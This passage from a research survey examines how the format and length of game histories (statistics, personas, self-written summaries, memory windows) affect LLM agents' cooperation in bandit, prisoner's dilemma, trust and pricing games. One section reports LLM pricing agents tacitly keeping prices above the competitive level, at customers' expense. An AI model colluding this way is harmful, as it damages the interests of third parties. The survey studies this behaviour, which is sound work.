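Averages also helped Qwen3-32B, a more recent, mid-sized open model. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports its results after nine turns. When the options had neutral names, averages reduced regret from 0.23 to 0.16 in one task and from 0.38 to 0.15 in another, and the model tried a mean of three different options instead of about two. When the names pointed to the wrong option, averages helped only a little. In the worst case, they reduced regret from 1.00 to 0.79.

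The hint to explore still matters. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) finds that models not explicitly told to explore often commit early to a worse option. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training small models on bandits lowered their regret but increased their suffix failures. As with GPT-4's rewards, one measure can improve while the other worsens.

Giving the model averages has become a common default. The prompt in *DORA Explorer* (2026) lists the number of presses and the average reward for each of five colored buttons, but not the individual rounds. Leaving out the rounds is safe in a bandit task but not against an opponent who reacts to the model's choices.

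### One history in four layouts

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tests the effect of statistics in a game with an opponent. Two copies of a model played the ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times with each of the four layouts (table or narrative, with or without statistics), at temperature 0.3. All four layouts kept the full list of rounds in the prompt, so the experiment measures the effect of adding statistics to the record, not of replacing the record with them.

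In other versions, the researchers kept the history format fixed and changed the description of the game or the format of the persona, a short text describing the kind of player the model should be. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

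| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the history | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Description of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Format of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |

Each version produced 600 decisions (30 runs, two players, ten rounds), so GPT-5.2's 6.2-point difference amounts to about 37 decisions. GPT-5.2 cooperated most with the plain table and least with the plain narrative. Adding statistics raised its cooperation by 1.8 points in the narrative and lowered it by 1.3 points in the table, so statistics had no consistent effect.

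Gemini's shift of 13.8 points, or 83 decisions, was not statistically significant, although it was more than twice as large as GPT-5.2's. Gemini's games must have varied much more from run to run. Thirty runs were too few to tell its shift from chance, so the result does not show that Gemini ignores the format.

The procedure could also obscure small differences between layouts. If the program could not read an action from a model's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a layout that led to more unreadable answers would make the model look less cooperative.

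### The persona mattered more

The persona described a strategic player who maximizes its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behavior and adapts to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote it as prose, as a bullet list and as a table of labels and values. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of decisions with the prose, 97.0 percent with the table and 23.0 percent with the bullet list. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was 77.7 percentage points lower with the bullet list than with the prose, and 14.3 points lower with the table.

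The three texts differ in wording. The prose ends with an instruction to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the bullet list makes staying strategic and competitive a separate item. Some of the effect may come from this wording, but a difference of 75 points is hard to explain that way, because the table uses nearly the same phrases as the list.

Descriptions of the game had intermediate effects. One version described the actions as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, which raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. Another called cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection riskier. This is misleading because a defector is sure of at least 1 point, while a cooperator may get nothing.

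### Amplification between two copies

A change in the prompt can have a different effect depending on whether the opponent reacts to the player's moves. Suppose a player normally cooperates but defects once by accident in round 2 of a ten-round game. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the player's cooperation rate falls from 100 to 90 percent. If both players use grim trigger, the opponent defects from round 3 on and the player from round 4 on, so 4 of their 20 moves are cooperative.

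*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* measures this by playing each model against four fixed opponents (tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector) as well as against a copy of itself. For a given pair of prompt versions, let Δₒ be the change in cooperation against opponent o. The sensitivity against fixed opponents is the average size of that change, ignoring its direction:

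S_fixed = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|) / 4.

S_LLM is the size of the change in self-play, and the amplification is A = S_LLM − S_fixed. Interaction between copies enlarged the effect of the prompt if A is positive and reduced it if A is negative. The next table shows S_fixed and then S_LLM, in percentage points.

| Versions compared | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as prose or bullet list | 27.1, then 75.2 | 31.5, then 77.7 | 7.0, then 35.7 | 10.1, then 1.3 |
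| Persona as prose or table | 58.9, then 1.2 | 42.9, then 14.3 | 7.4, then 36.0 | 5.5, then 7.7 |
| History as plain table or as narrative with statistics | 3.0, then 4.3 | 8.9, then 2.5 | 1.8, then 13.8 | 1.2, then 0.5 |

Whether self-play amplifies an effect depends on the model and the change. In self-play, GPT-5.2's response to the bullet list nearly tripled, but its response to the table persona almost disappeared, because two copies cooperated nearly all the time with either the table or the prose. Self-play alone would have made the table and the prose look interchangeable, although the choice between them changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average against fixed opponents.

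For the history format, GPT-5.2 showed no detectable amplification in any of the six pairs of layouts, Gemini amplified two of the six differences, and Claude's sensitivity shrank in all six. Adding statistics to the narrative changed Claude's cooperation by 11.4 points on average against fixed opponents, compared with 2.3 points in self-play, so the small shifts in self-play understate how much the layout can matter to Claude. The intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the findings could be due to chance.

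### Summaries that a model writes for itself

Wong and colleagues replaced the full history with summaries of at most 25 tokens. They tested these summaries on open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, usually in ten runs per condition. Scores range from 0 to 1.

The summaries worked best in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven of eight models improved, four of them significantly. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.46 to 0.70 and Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.81 to 0.98. The best move depends only on where the disks are now, so the player doesn't need to remember earlier moves.

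In Messenger, a game in which the player collects a message and delivers it while avoiding an enemy, four models improved with summaries and four got worse. DeepSeek-R1-14B's average score rose from 0.53 to a perfect 1.00. The paper also reports a spread of 0.17 around that average, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Without a summary, this model moved back and forth between directions, but it kept to its plan when given a note such as "Agent moves north toward the dog to get the message".

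Other models wrote summaries that did not help them. Llama 3.1 8B recorded that it did not yet have the message and that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby, but left out how far away they were. In BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, weaker models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they had not, then treated the task as complete and stopped. When Qwen3-VL-32B had to open doors, it scored 0.80 without summaries and 0.40 with them, though the drop was not statistically significant with only ten runs.

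Wong and colleagues also had a program write a correct summary of the Hanoi puzzle, to separate the value of a short record from the quality of the model's writing. The table shows the results over five runs.

| Model | Full history | Model-written summary | Program-written summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

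The first two models' own summaries gave about two thirds of the gain from a perfect summary. The smallest model could not use even a correct summary. The exact proportions are uncertain because the full-history scores differ between the two Hanoi experiments (0.46 and 0.35 for DeepSeek-R1-14B), a gap almost half as large as the gain from summarising.

A repeated game is harder to summarize than Hanoi. In Hanoi the model can describe the whole situation in one sentence, but in a repeated game the facts a player needs depend on the players' strategies, and a model cannot tell in advance which facts will matter.

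### Pricing agents with their own notes

Models can also write notes that they read alongside the record. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026), two models set prices for competing products over 300 periods. In every period, each model received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods. It also received two files it had written in the previous period, one with its plans and one with its insights, and it rewrote both before choosing a price. The instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars. The models could communicate only through their prices.

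A unit costs 1 to produce. In the Nash equilibrium of a one-period game, both sellers would charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. Prices between these levels raise profits at the expense of customers, so economists watch for them as a sign of collusion.

GPT-4 played 21 games with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. When they repeated the profit goal instead, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues repeated the second version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72, and each seller earned 27.19 per period, compared with 22.29 in the equilibrium and 33.75 under a monopoly.

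Two tests examined what the notes contributed. In the first, a GPT-4 seller with no competitor had to find the monopoly price, with 12 runs for each version. The model wrote notes in every version, but the program erased some of them before the next period.

| Notes kept | Runs that settled on the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| Plans and insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans only | 12 of 12 |
| Insights only | 11 of 12 |
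| None | 6 of 12 |

Either file was enough. Without its notes, the model still had 100 periods of data, so it mainly lost its interpretation of the data and its intentions. In the routing game, by contrast, GPT-4o did worse when the prompt contained its earlier reasoning. But the notes are short and the model rewrites them each period, while a transcript keeps every old reply.

In the second test, Fish and colleagues reset finished two-seller games to a point between periods 2 and 13, replaced one model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the equilibrium price and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038.

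The notes therefore influence prices in the direction of their content, and a reader can partly check a model's strategy by reading them. How much they raise prices over a whole game is less clear, because each trial measured only one price and erasing the insights may have had an effect of its own. Explicit worries about price wars were also rare, appearing in only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the plans. Fish and colleagues removed all notes only in tests with a single seller, so their results do not show whether two sellers without notes would also keep prices high.

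*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a harsher market, where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one gets all the customers, so the equilibrium price is close to cost. Models that chose a price every period from a raw history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. In another setup, models received a summarized history with their own earlier plans and insights, and updated a set of price probabilities only every 25 periods. Their prices moved toward the equilibrium, so keeping notes was not enough to keep prices high.

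As in the bridge network, the summarized record led the players to the equilibrium and to lower payoffs. But Bichler and colleagues also changed the kind of answer and the interval between decisions, so they cannot attribute the difference to the summary alone. They explain it by arguing that a raw list of rival prices makes a shared high price easy to notice and maintain, whereas a model working from summaries responds to a failed high price by going lower.

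### Why the routing effect was larger

The results of the routing experiment and the prisoner's dilemma in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* seem to conflict on whether the form of the record matters. The two setups differ in at least five ways, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

| | Routing game | Ten-round prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 and three others |
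| Players | 18 | 2 |
| Rounds | 40 | 10 |
| Change in the record | Transcript or list of rounds | Table or narrative, with or without statistics |
| Earlier reasoning in the prompt | Only in transcripts | Never |

The last row probably matters most. Goodyear and colleagues' summaries removed all of GPT-4o's earlier reasoning, while every version of the prisoner's dilemma contained only moves and payoffs. The second experiment found small effects, but it compared records that were already short and did not test the effect of old reasoning, which could still be large.

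The routing game has more rounds, which makes this difference larger. In the last round, the model in the prisoner's dilemma reads nine lines, while a driver with a transcript in the routing game reads 39 of its own replies, each with reasoning about a situation that has since changed.

Arithmetic matters more in some games than in others. After 100 rounds with five buttons, a player who has pressed each button 20 times expects about 12 rewards from the best one and 8 from each of the others. If the player counts two too few for the best button and two too many for another, those two buttons look equal, so correct averages help. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who responds to the opponent's latest move needs only the last line of the record, so statistics add little. The need for accurate counts in the button game would explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues found some benefit from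 averages even though neither of their records contained earlier reasoning.

A record that makes each player focus on the latest round does much more harm in the routing game than when two copies of a model cooperate. If eighteen drivers react to that round in the same way, they all end up on the same road. Two copies that both cooperate do well by reacting in the same way, and after a few such rounds nearly every line of the record is identical, so there is little to misread.

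Model generation is the weakest of the five explanations. GPT-5.2 is more than a year newer than the version of GPT-4o in the routing game and may well process long transcripts better. But its cooperation changed by 75 points when its persona was rewritten as a bullet list, so newer models can still react strongly to format.

Running the prisoner's dilemma for 40 rounds, with and without the models' earlier reasoning, would directly test the two most likely causes. Each version would take 2,400 model calls for 30 runs.

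## How many past rounds the model sees

An experimenter can shorten the prompt by showing fewer past rounds while keeping the format of the record. Liu and colleagues tested how this affects cooperation in seven open-weight models, using history lengths of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. In most of their games, models cooperated less when they saw more past rounds, an effect the researchers call the memory curse.

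### Four games, up to 500 rounds

The models were Google's Gemma-3-12B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B, Mistral-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. All seven are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

In every game, a model played against copies of itself, and in the main experiment all copies saw the same number of past rounds. Each line of the record covered one round and gave the players' moves and the payoff of the copy reading it. The models reasoned in writing before each move, but the program did not include this reasoning in the next prompt. Old reasoning may have caused the herding in the routing game, but it did not affect later moves here.

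| Game | Players | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect | Lone defector gets | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 50% |
| Public goods game | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Trust game | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 62.5% |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. If the claims differ, both players get the lower amount, but the player who claimed it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. The last column applies the grim trigger calculation from the prisoner's dilemma to each game. Liu and colleagues told the models that the chance of another round was 99 percent, so players who can see past moves could sustain full cooperation in all four games.

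Each setting had three runs. The paper reports 378,000 reasoning traces, exactly 500 for each of the 756 games, so every game apparently ran to the 500-round limit. If chance had really ended the games, about 63 percent would have stopped within 100 rounds.

### Where cooperation fell and where it held

The table shows average cooperation rates, in percent, for eight of the 28 pairs of model and game.

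| Game and model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public goods, Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
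| Trust game, GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

Without any record, 24 of the 28 pairs cooperated less than half the time. A record of one or two rounds raised cooperation sharply in most of them. The effect of longer records depended on both the model and the game. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1 percent at two rounds to 20.6 percent at 80, with the steepest drop between three rounds (84.9 percent) and five. In the same game, five of the other six models cooperated almost always at every record length from 1 to 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B was one of them, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game.

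Liu and colleagues classify 18 pairs as cursed and 10 as immune, where immune means that cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more at all history lengths. That threshold can apply only from two rounds up, because Llama-4-Scout-17B, which they count as immune in the traveler's dilemma, cooperated 0.4 percent of the time there when it saw one round. They also count Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as immune in the trust game, although it cooperated 90.2 percent of the time at ten rounds. Between two rounds and 80, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of the cursed pairs and by 3 to 12 points in the other three, which all involve Mistral-7B.

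The results also varied more between runs as the record grew. The standard deviation for Llama-4-Scout-17B in the public goods game was 0.2 points at two rounds and 24.0 at 80. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 percent cooperation in the traveler's dilemma at 40 rounds, with a standard deviation of 46.6. Three runs can produce those figures only if the model cooperated almost always in one run and almost never in the other two.

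A small standard deviation does not guarantee that a cooperation rate is reliable. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 5.2 percent of decisions in the public goods game at 80 rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. When Liu and colleagues reported the same condition as a baseline for another test, the rate was 21.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points. The direction of the effect across many pairs is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

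### How one defection can spread

Players forgive sooner when the window is short, because old defections drop out of it. Suppose a model defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds. A two-round record will contain at least one of these defections 2 percent of the time, and an 80-round record 55 percent of the time. With the 80-round record, any retaliation by the partner adds another defection that both players will see for the next 80 rounds.

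Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the trust game fits this account. With two rounds in view, it responded to a defection by switching to cooperation to try to break the pattern. With 80 rounds in view, its reasoning in round 256 was that its opponent always defected, so it kept defecting.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a long list of defections makes a language model more likely to continue the list, and that the model also overlooks future gains when it reasons about those rounds. They ran four tests to investigate the cause.

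### Words in the reasoning

They first counted words from two lists in the reasoning traces: forward-looking terms, such as "future", "signal" and "mutual benefit", and terms about risk and past behavior, such as "betray", "punish" and "pattern". At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms averaged 50.4 percent of all matches in the immune pairs and 34.0 percent in the cursed pairs.

Another pair of word lists measured cooperative and defensive language. As the record grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per 1,000 words, while its defensive words fell only slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9.

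These counts do not show whether the wording changed before or after cooperation collapsed. The change may be a result of the collapse, since a model whose partner has stopped cooperating has little reason to write about mutual benefit. The word lists are also crude. "Consistently" counts as a backward-looking word, but Llama-4-Scout-17B used it to describe 80 rounds of unbroken cooperation, which it then continued.

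### Training a model to look ahead

To test whether the style of reasoning affects behavior, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. They had Llama-3.3-70B score 12,000 examples of reasoning by six models and kept those that scored highly for forward-looking content, logic and attention to the actual history. Further filtering left 1,751 examples for training. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters to the model and trains only those.

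| Game | 2 rounds, before | 2 rounds, after | 80 rounds, before | 80 rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Public goods game | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 |

Training on one game raised cooperation in the other three but hardly changed the model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

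The result is weaker evidence about the cause of the memory curse. Liu and colleagues selected examples by reasoning style, not action, but 98 percent of the selected examples ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate, with the forward-looking style as a by-product. The training also raised cooperation when the model saw only two past rounds, where a long record cannot be the problem. A control model trained on cooperative examples with a different reasoning style would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

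Liu and colleagues argue that the model did not simply memorize an action label, because "A0" means cooperation in the public goods game but the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. The argument holds for the traveler's dilemma, but their prompts also use "A0" for cooperation in the other two games. The traveler's dilemma also had the least stable results. At 20 rounds the trained model averaged 74.4 percent over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 45.2, because some runs still fell into a race to the lowest claim.

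### Invented cooperation

In the strongest test, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game record at 80 rounds and replaced all but the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the result with those from ordinary records of two and 80 rounds.

| Model | Latest 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
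| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

All five models cooperated more when shown the altered 80-round record than when shown the real one, so a long record does not by itself prevent cooperation. The increase shrank as the share of real rounds grew. With 40 invented rounds and 40 real ones, Llama-4-Scout-17B's cooperation rate fell back to 11.6 percent.

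The table also shows that replacing old rounds has a larger effect than deleting them. The models cooperated 8 to 47 points more when 78 invented rounds preceded the two real ones than when they saw only the two real rounds. Replacing the old rounds removed evidence of defection, but it also added false evidence that the partner was reliable. A model that continues the most common pattern in its prompt would respond the same way as one that reasons about trust, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

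One variant of the traveler's dilemma experiment mixed invented rounds of full cooperation with invented rounds of full defection, in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 percent of the time when all the invented rounds were cooperative and 3.1 percent when they were mixed. Both Llama models cooperated in almost every round in both cases.

### Choosing without written reasoning

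Liu and colleagues also ran all the games without chain-of-thought, asking only for an action. For each model, they report the game in which this helped most. At 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 100 percent in the trust game, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rose from 8.0 to 85.2 percent in the traveler's dilemma.

These are the most favorable cases. Across all 28 pairs at 80 rounds, removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17, made no difference in seven and lowered it in four, for an average gain of about 10 points. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53.0 percent to zero.

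Without reasoning, some models gave the same answer whatever the record contained. At nearly every history length, Gemma-3-12B never cooperated in the public goods game and always cooperated in the traveler's dilemma. Such a model avoids the memory curse only because its choices don't depend on what its opponent does. The exception is a history length of three rounds, where Gemma's cooperation rates in these games were 79.2 and 64.0 percent, close to its rates with reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B also changed abruptly at three rounds, so the results reported for that length may come from games in which the models did reason.

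Cooperation still collapsed in the two GPT-OSS models. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 90.6 percent with two rounds of history to 1.6 percent with 80. OpenAI built both as reasoning models, so they may have reasoned first even when told to give only the action. Written reasoning made the memory curse worse in some pairs, but the test does not show that the curse depends on it.

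### A short record against a long one

In another experiment on the trust game, one copy of a model saw two past rounds and the other saw 80. In all five models tested, the copy with the short record cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the copy with the short record cooperated 32.3 percent of the time and the copy with the long record 4.2 percent. When both copies had short records, they cooperated 45.2 percent of the time.

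Shortening a player's record of past rounds raises the pair's combined payoff but puts that player at a disadvantage. The paper's average payoffs fit a game in which a lone defector gets 20 points and a lone cooperator gets 2, so a player falls 18 points behind in each round where only that player cooperates. A gap of 28.1 percentage points between the players' cooperation rates therefore produces a payoff gap of about 5 points a round (0.281 × 18). A developer has reason to shorten the agents' records only if they control both agents.

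A cooperation rate near 50 percent need not be a failure with these payoffs, because two players who took turns defecting would average 11 points, slightly more than the 10 points from steady cooperation. But long records lowered payoffs. Llama-3.3-70B earned 8.20 points a round at a history length of two and 4.66 at a length of 80.

In the three-player public goods game, the effect of mixing long and short records depended on the model. Groups of GPT-OSS-20B players cooperated 47.4 percent of the time when all three had short records, 28.2 percent when one had a long record, and 15.9 percent when two did. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B players cooperated about 90 percent of the time, more than groups whose members all had records of the same length.

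### Other window tests

Fontana and colleagues found the opposite effect for Llama 2. Against an opponent that always defected, it soon stopped cooperating, and with a ten-round window it kept defecting until the end. When it could see all 100 rounds, it soon began to cooperate again and cooperated fully after round 50, which earned it nothing. They chose the ten-round window for their main experiments because it produced the behavior they expected, so their description of Llama 2 depends on that choice. Window size made no difference for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

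In the prisoner's dilemma games of Tewolde and colleagues, windows of two, three and four rounds made little difference when players kept the same partner. This is compatible with the memory curse, because Liu and colleagues found most of the losses at longer windows. Tewolde and colleagues' games were also short, averaging three to ten rounds, because the chance of another round was 70 to 90 percent.

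When players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's past moves, they cooperated more if the window of past moves was shorter. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though this should in theory make cooperation harder. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, but this does not explain the second result.

### Agents that can walk away

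Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found that even a very short memory can reduce cooperation. They placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane in a simulation called the Social Particle Swarm. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move, then played the prisoner's dilemma with every other agent within a fixed distance. The stakes were higher between agents that were closer together.

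Each agent could see its latest encounters with each neighbor, from 0 to 3 of them depending on the memory length. In the main experiment, each agent also had random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

| Encounters shown per neighbor | Cooperation, with personalities (10 trials) | Average number of neighbors | Cooperation, without personalities (3 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
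| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 | 50.9% |

Cooperative agents formed one large cluster when they had no memory. When they remembered one encounter, clusters formed and broke up repeatedly, and when they remembered three, most agents ended up defecting alone.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that cooperation usually rose when models went from no history to one or two rounds, but a memory length of 0 means something different in the two studies. Hishiki and colleagues always showed each neighbor's current strategy, so even agents with no memory knew who was defecting. Their zero-memory condition is closer to a history length of one round.

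The agents also read about defections that no agent had chosen. The program made half of the agents defect at the start, and in every step it reversed each agent's choice with a probability of 3 percent. If an agent has 17.6 neighbors who all want to cooperate, it will see at least one accidental defection among their current strategies about 41 percent of the time. If it can also see three past encounters with each neighbor, this rises to about 88 percent.

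Agents in this simulation move around a plane, so their partners can change. Players with a fixed partner can punish a defection and later return to cooperation, but an agent here can leave instead. The program keeps its record of past encounters with a neighbor who has moved away, but the two cannot resume cooperating unless they meet again. Not all movement was strategic, and defectors tended to drift left and cooperators toward the upper right, probably because of how the model usually chooses an angle.

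Giving the agents personalities made the decline much steeper. More agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55), and Hishiki and colleagues suggest that less agreeable or more anxious agents started the distrust, which spread through the population. Without personalities, agents with three encounters in memory still cooperated about half the time.

Hishiki and colleagues also used a program to rate the emotional tone of sentences about the past in the agents' explanations, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The average fell from 0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. The drop also appeared in the first 30 steps alone, from 0.49 to −0.09, and they conclude from this that the model interprets longer records more negatively. But agents could have met many defectors in 30 steps, so the tone may partly reflect what happened to them.

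### Erasing the record in the middle of a game

In all the experiments so far, the researchers fixed the window before the game began. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues changed the record during the game in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash each played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, the program either left the record alone, removed the opponent's defections, or kept only the latest three or seven rounds. In half of the runs, the models never saw a record.

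The table shows how cooperation changed, in percentage points, between the first 14 rounds and the last six.

| Change to the record | All runs | Runs with a record | Runs without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.4 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.1 | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Latest three rounds kept | −4.4 | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Latest seven rounds kept | −7.0 | −9.2 | −4.9 |

Monoli and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse of cooperation. Cooperation fell just as much when the program changed nothing, and among the runs with a record it fell less when the program removed the defections. The runs without a record had nothing to erase, yet their changes ranged from −0.7 to −6.0 points, so differences of about five points can arise by chance.

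Most of the decline in the runs with a record probably comes from the first move. The models cooperated in the first round and then mostly defected. That first move adds about seven percentage points to the average of the first 14 rounds and nothing to the average of the last six.

Even so, erasing defections did not restore cooperation in the amnesia study by Monoli and colleagues. This result is compatible with the test with invented rounds, in which Liu and colleagues replaced the evidence of defection with evidence of cooperation instead of only removing it. The other player in their games was also a copy of the model, which read an equally friendly record and could respond to cooperation. In the amnesia study, the opponent kept defecting, so returning to cooperation would have been a mistake.

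The models' reflections may also have preserved evidence from the erased rounds. In half of the runs, the models wrote a reflection after each round, and these stayed in the prompt when the program cut the record. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points with reflections and 2.7 points without them. A similar gap appeared when the program erased nothing, so the reflections may have encouraged defection whether or not the record was cut.

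### People with a limited record

Limited memory can help people cooperate too. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. The students changed partners at random after every round and did not know who they were playing, so they could use only the history on their screens, which showed the last zero to four rounds they had played with their current partner.

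In the second half of the experiment, cooperation was highest among students who saw two past rounds, at about 60 percent. This was significantly higher than among those who saw none or four. Without any history, cooperation fell to about 10 percent.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. Most students cooperated if their partner had done so in at least half of the rounds on the screen. If the partner cooperated in n of the last L rounds, the model gives the probability that such a student cooperates as

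P = (n / L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L), with α ≈ 0.097 and σ ≈ 0.30.

The second factor describes the temptation to exploit a partner who has always cooperated, which weakens as the record gets longer. After a perfect record, the probability of cooperating rises from 70 percent with one round to 91 percent with two and 99 percent with four. The first factor describes the damage done by defections, which grows with the length of the record even if their share stays the same. If the partner defected in half the rounds, the probability falls from 80 percent with two rounds to 76 percent with four.

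The formula fits the data well, but Ma and colleagues chose its two parameters to match the average cooperation rates in only four conditions. The students' choices are more direct evidence. Students who saw one round of mutual defection were more likely to return to cooperation than those who saw two or more. Gemma-3-12B similarly tried to break a cycle of defection when it saw two past rounds, but not when it saw 80.

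Students and language models can be compared only on very short records. When the students saw four past rounds on the screen, their cooperation still ended above 50 percent. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 98.7 percent of its trust game decisions when it saw five past rounds. Its cooperation collapsed only with longer records, which Ma and colleagues did not test.

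## How models turn recorded play into beliefs and actions

To use a record of past rounds, a model has to infer something about its opponent and then pick an action that suits the inference. In the games of Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 could predict an alternating opponent but matched it only after the prompt asked for the prediction first, so it failed at the second step. The moves alone usually do not show which step went wrong, because a model that misjudges its opponent can make the same bad move as one that judges it correctly but does not act on that judgment.

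A 2026 study separated the steps by examining the internal activity of three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the main games, two players chose between actions A and B, and the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. A program gave each player a fixed, hidden probability of choosing A, simulated up to 30 rounds, and listed them in the prompt. The model then chose an action for the next round, having played none of the earlier ones. Because the opponent did not react to earlier rounds, inferring its strategy meant estimating a single probability, which is much easier than recognizing tit-for-tat.

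### What a linear probe measures

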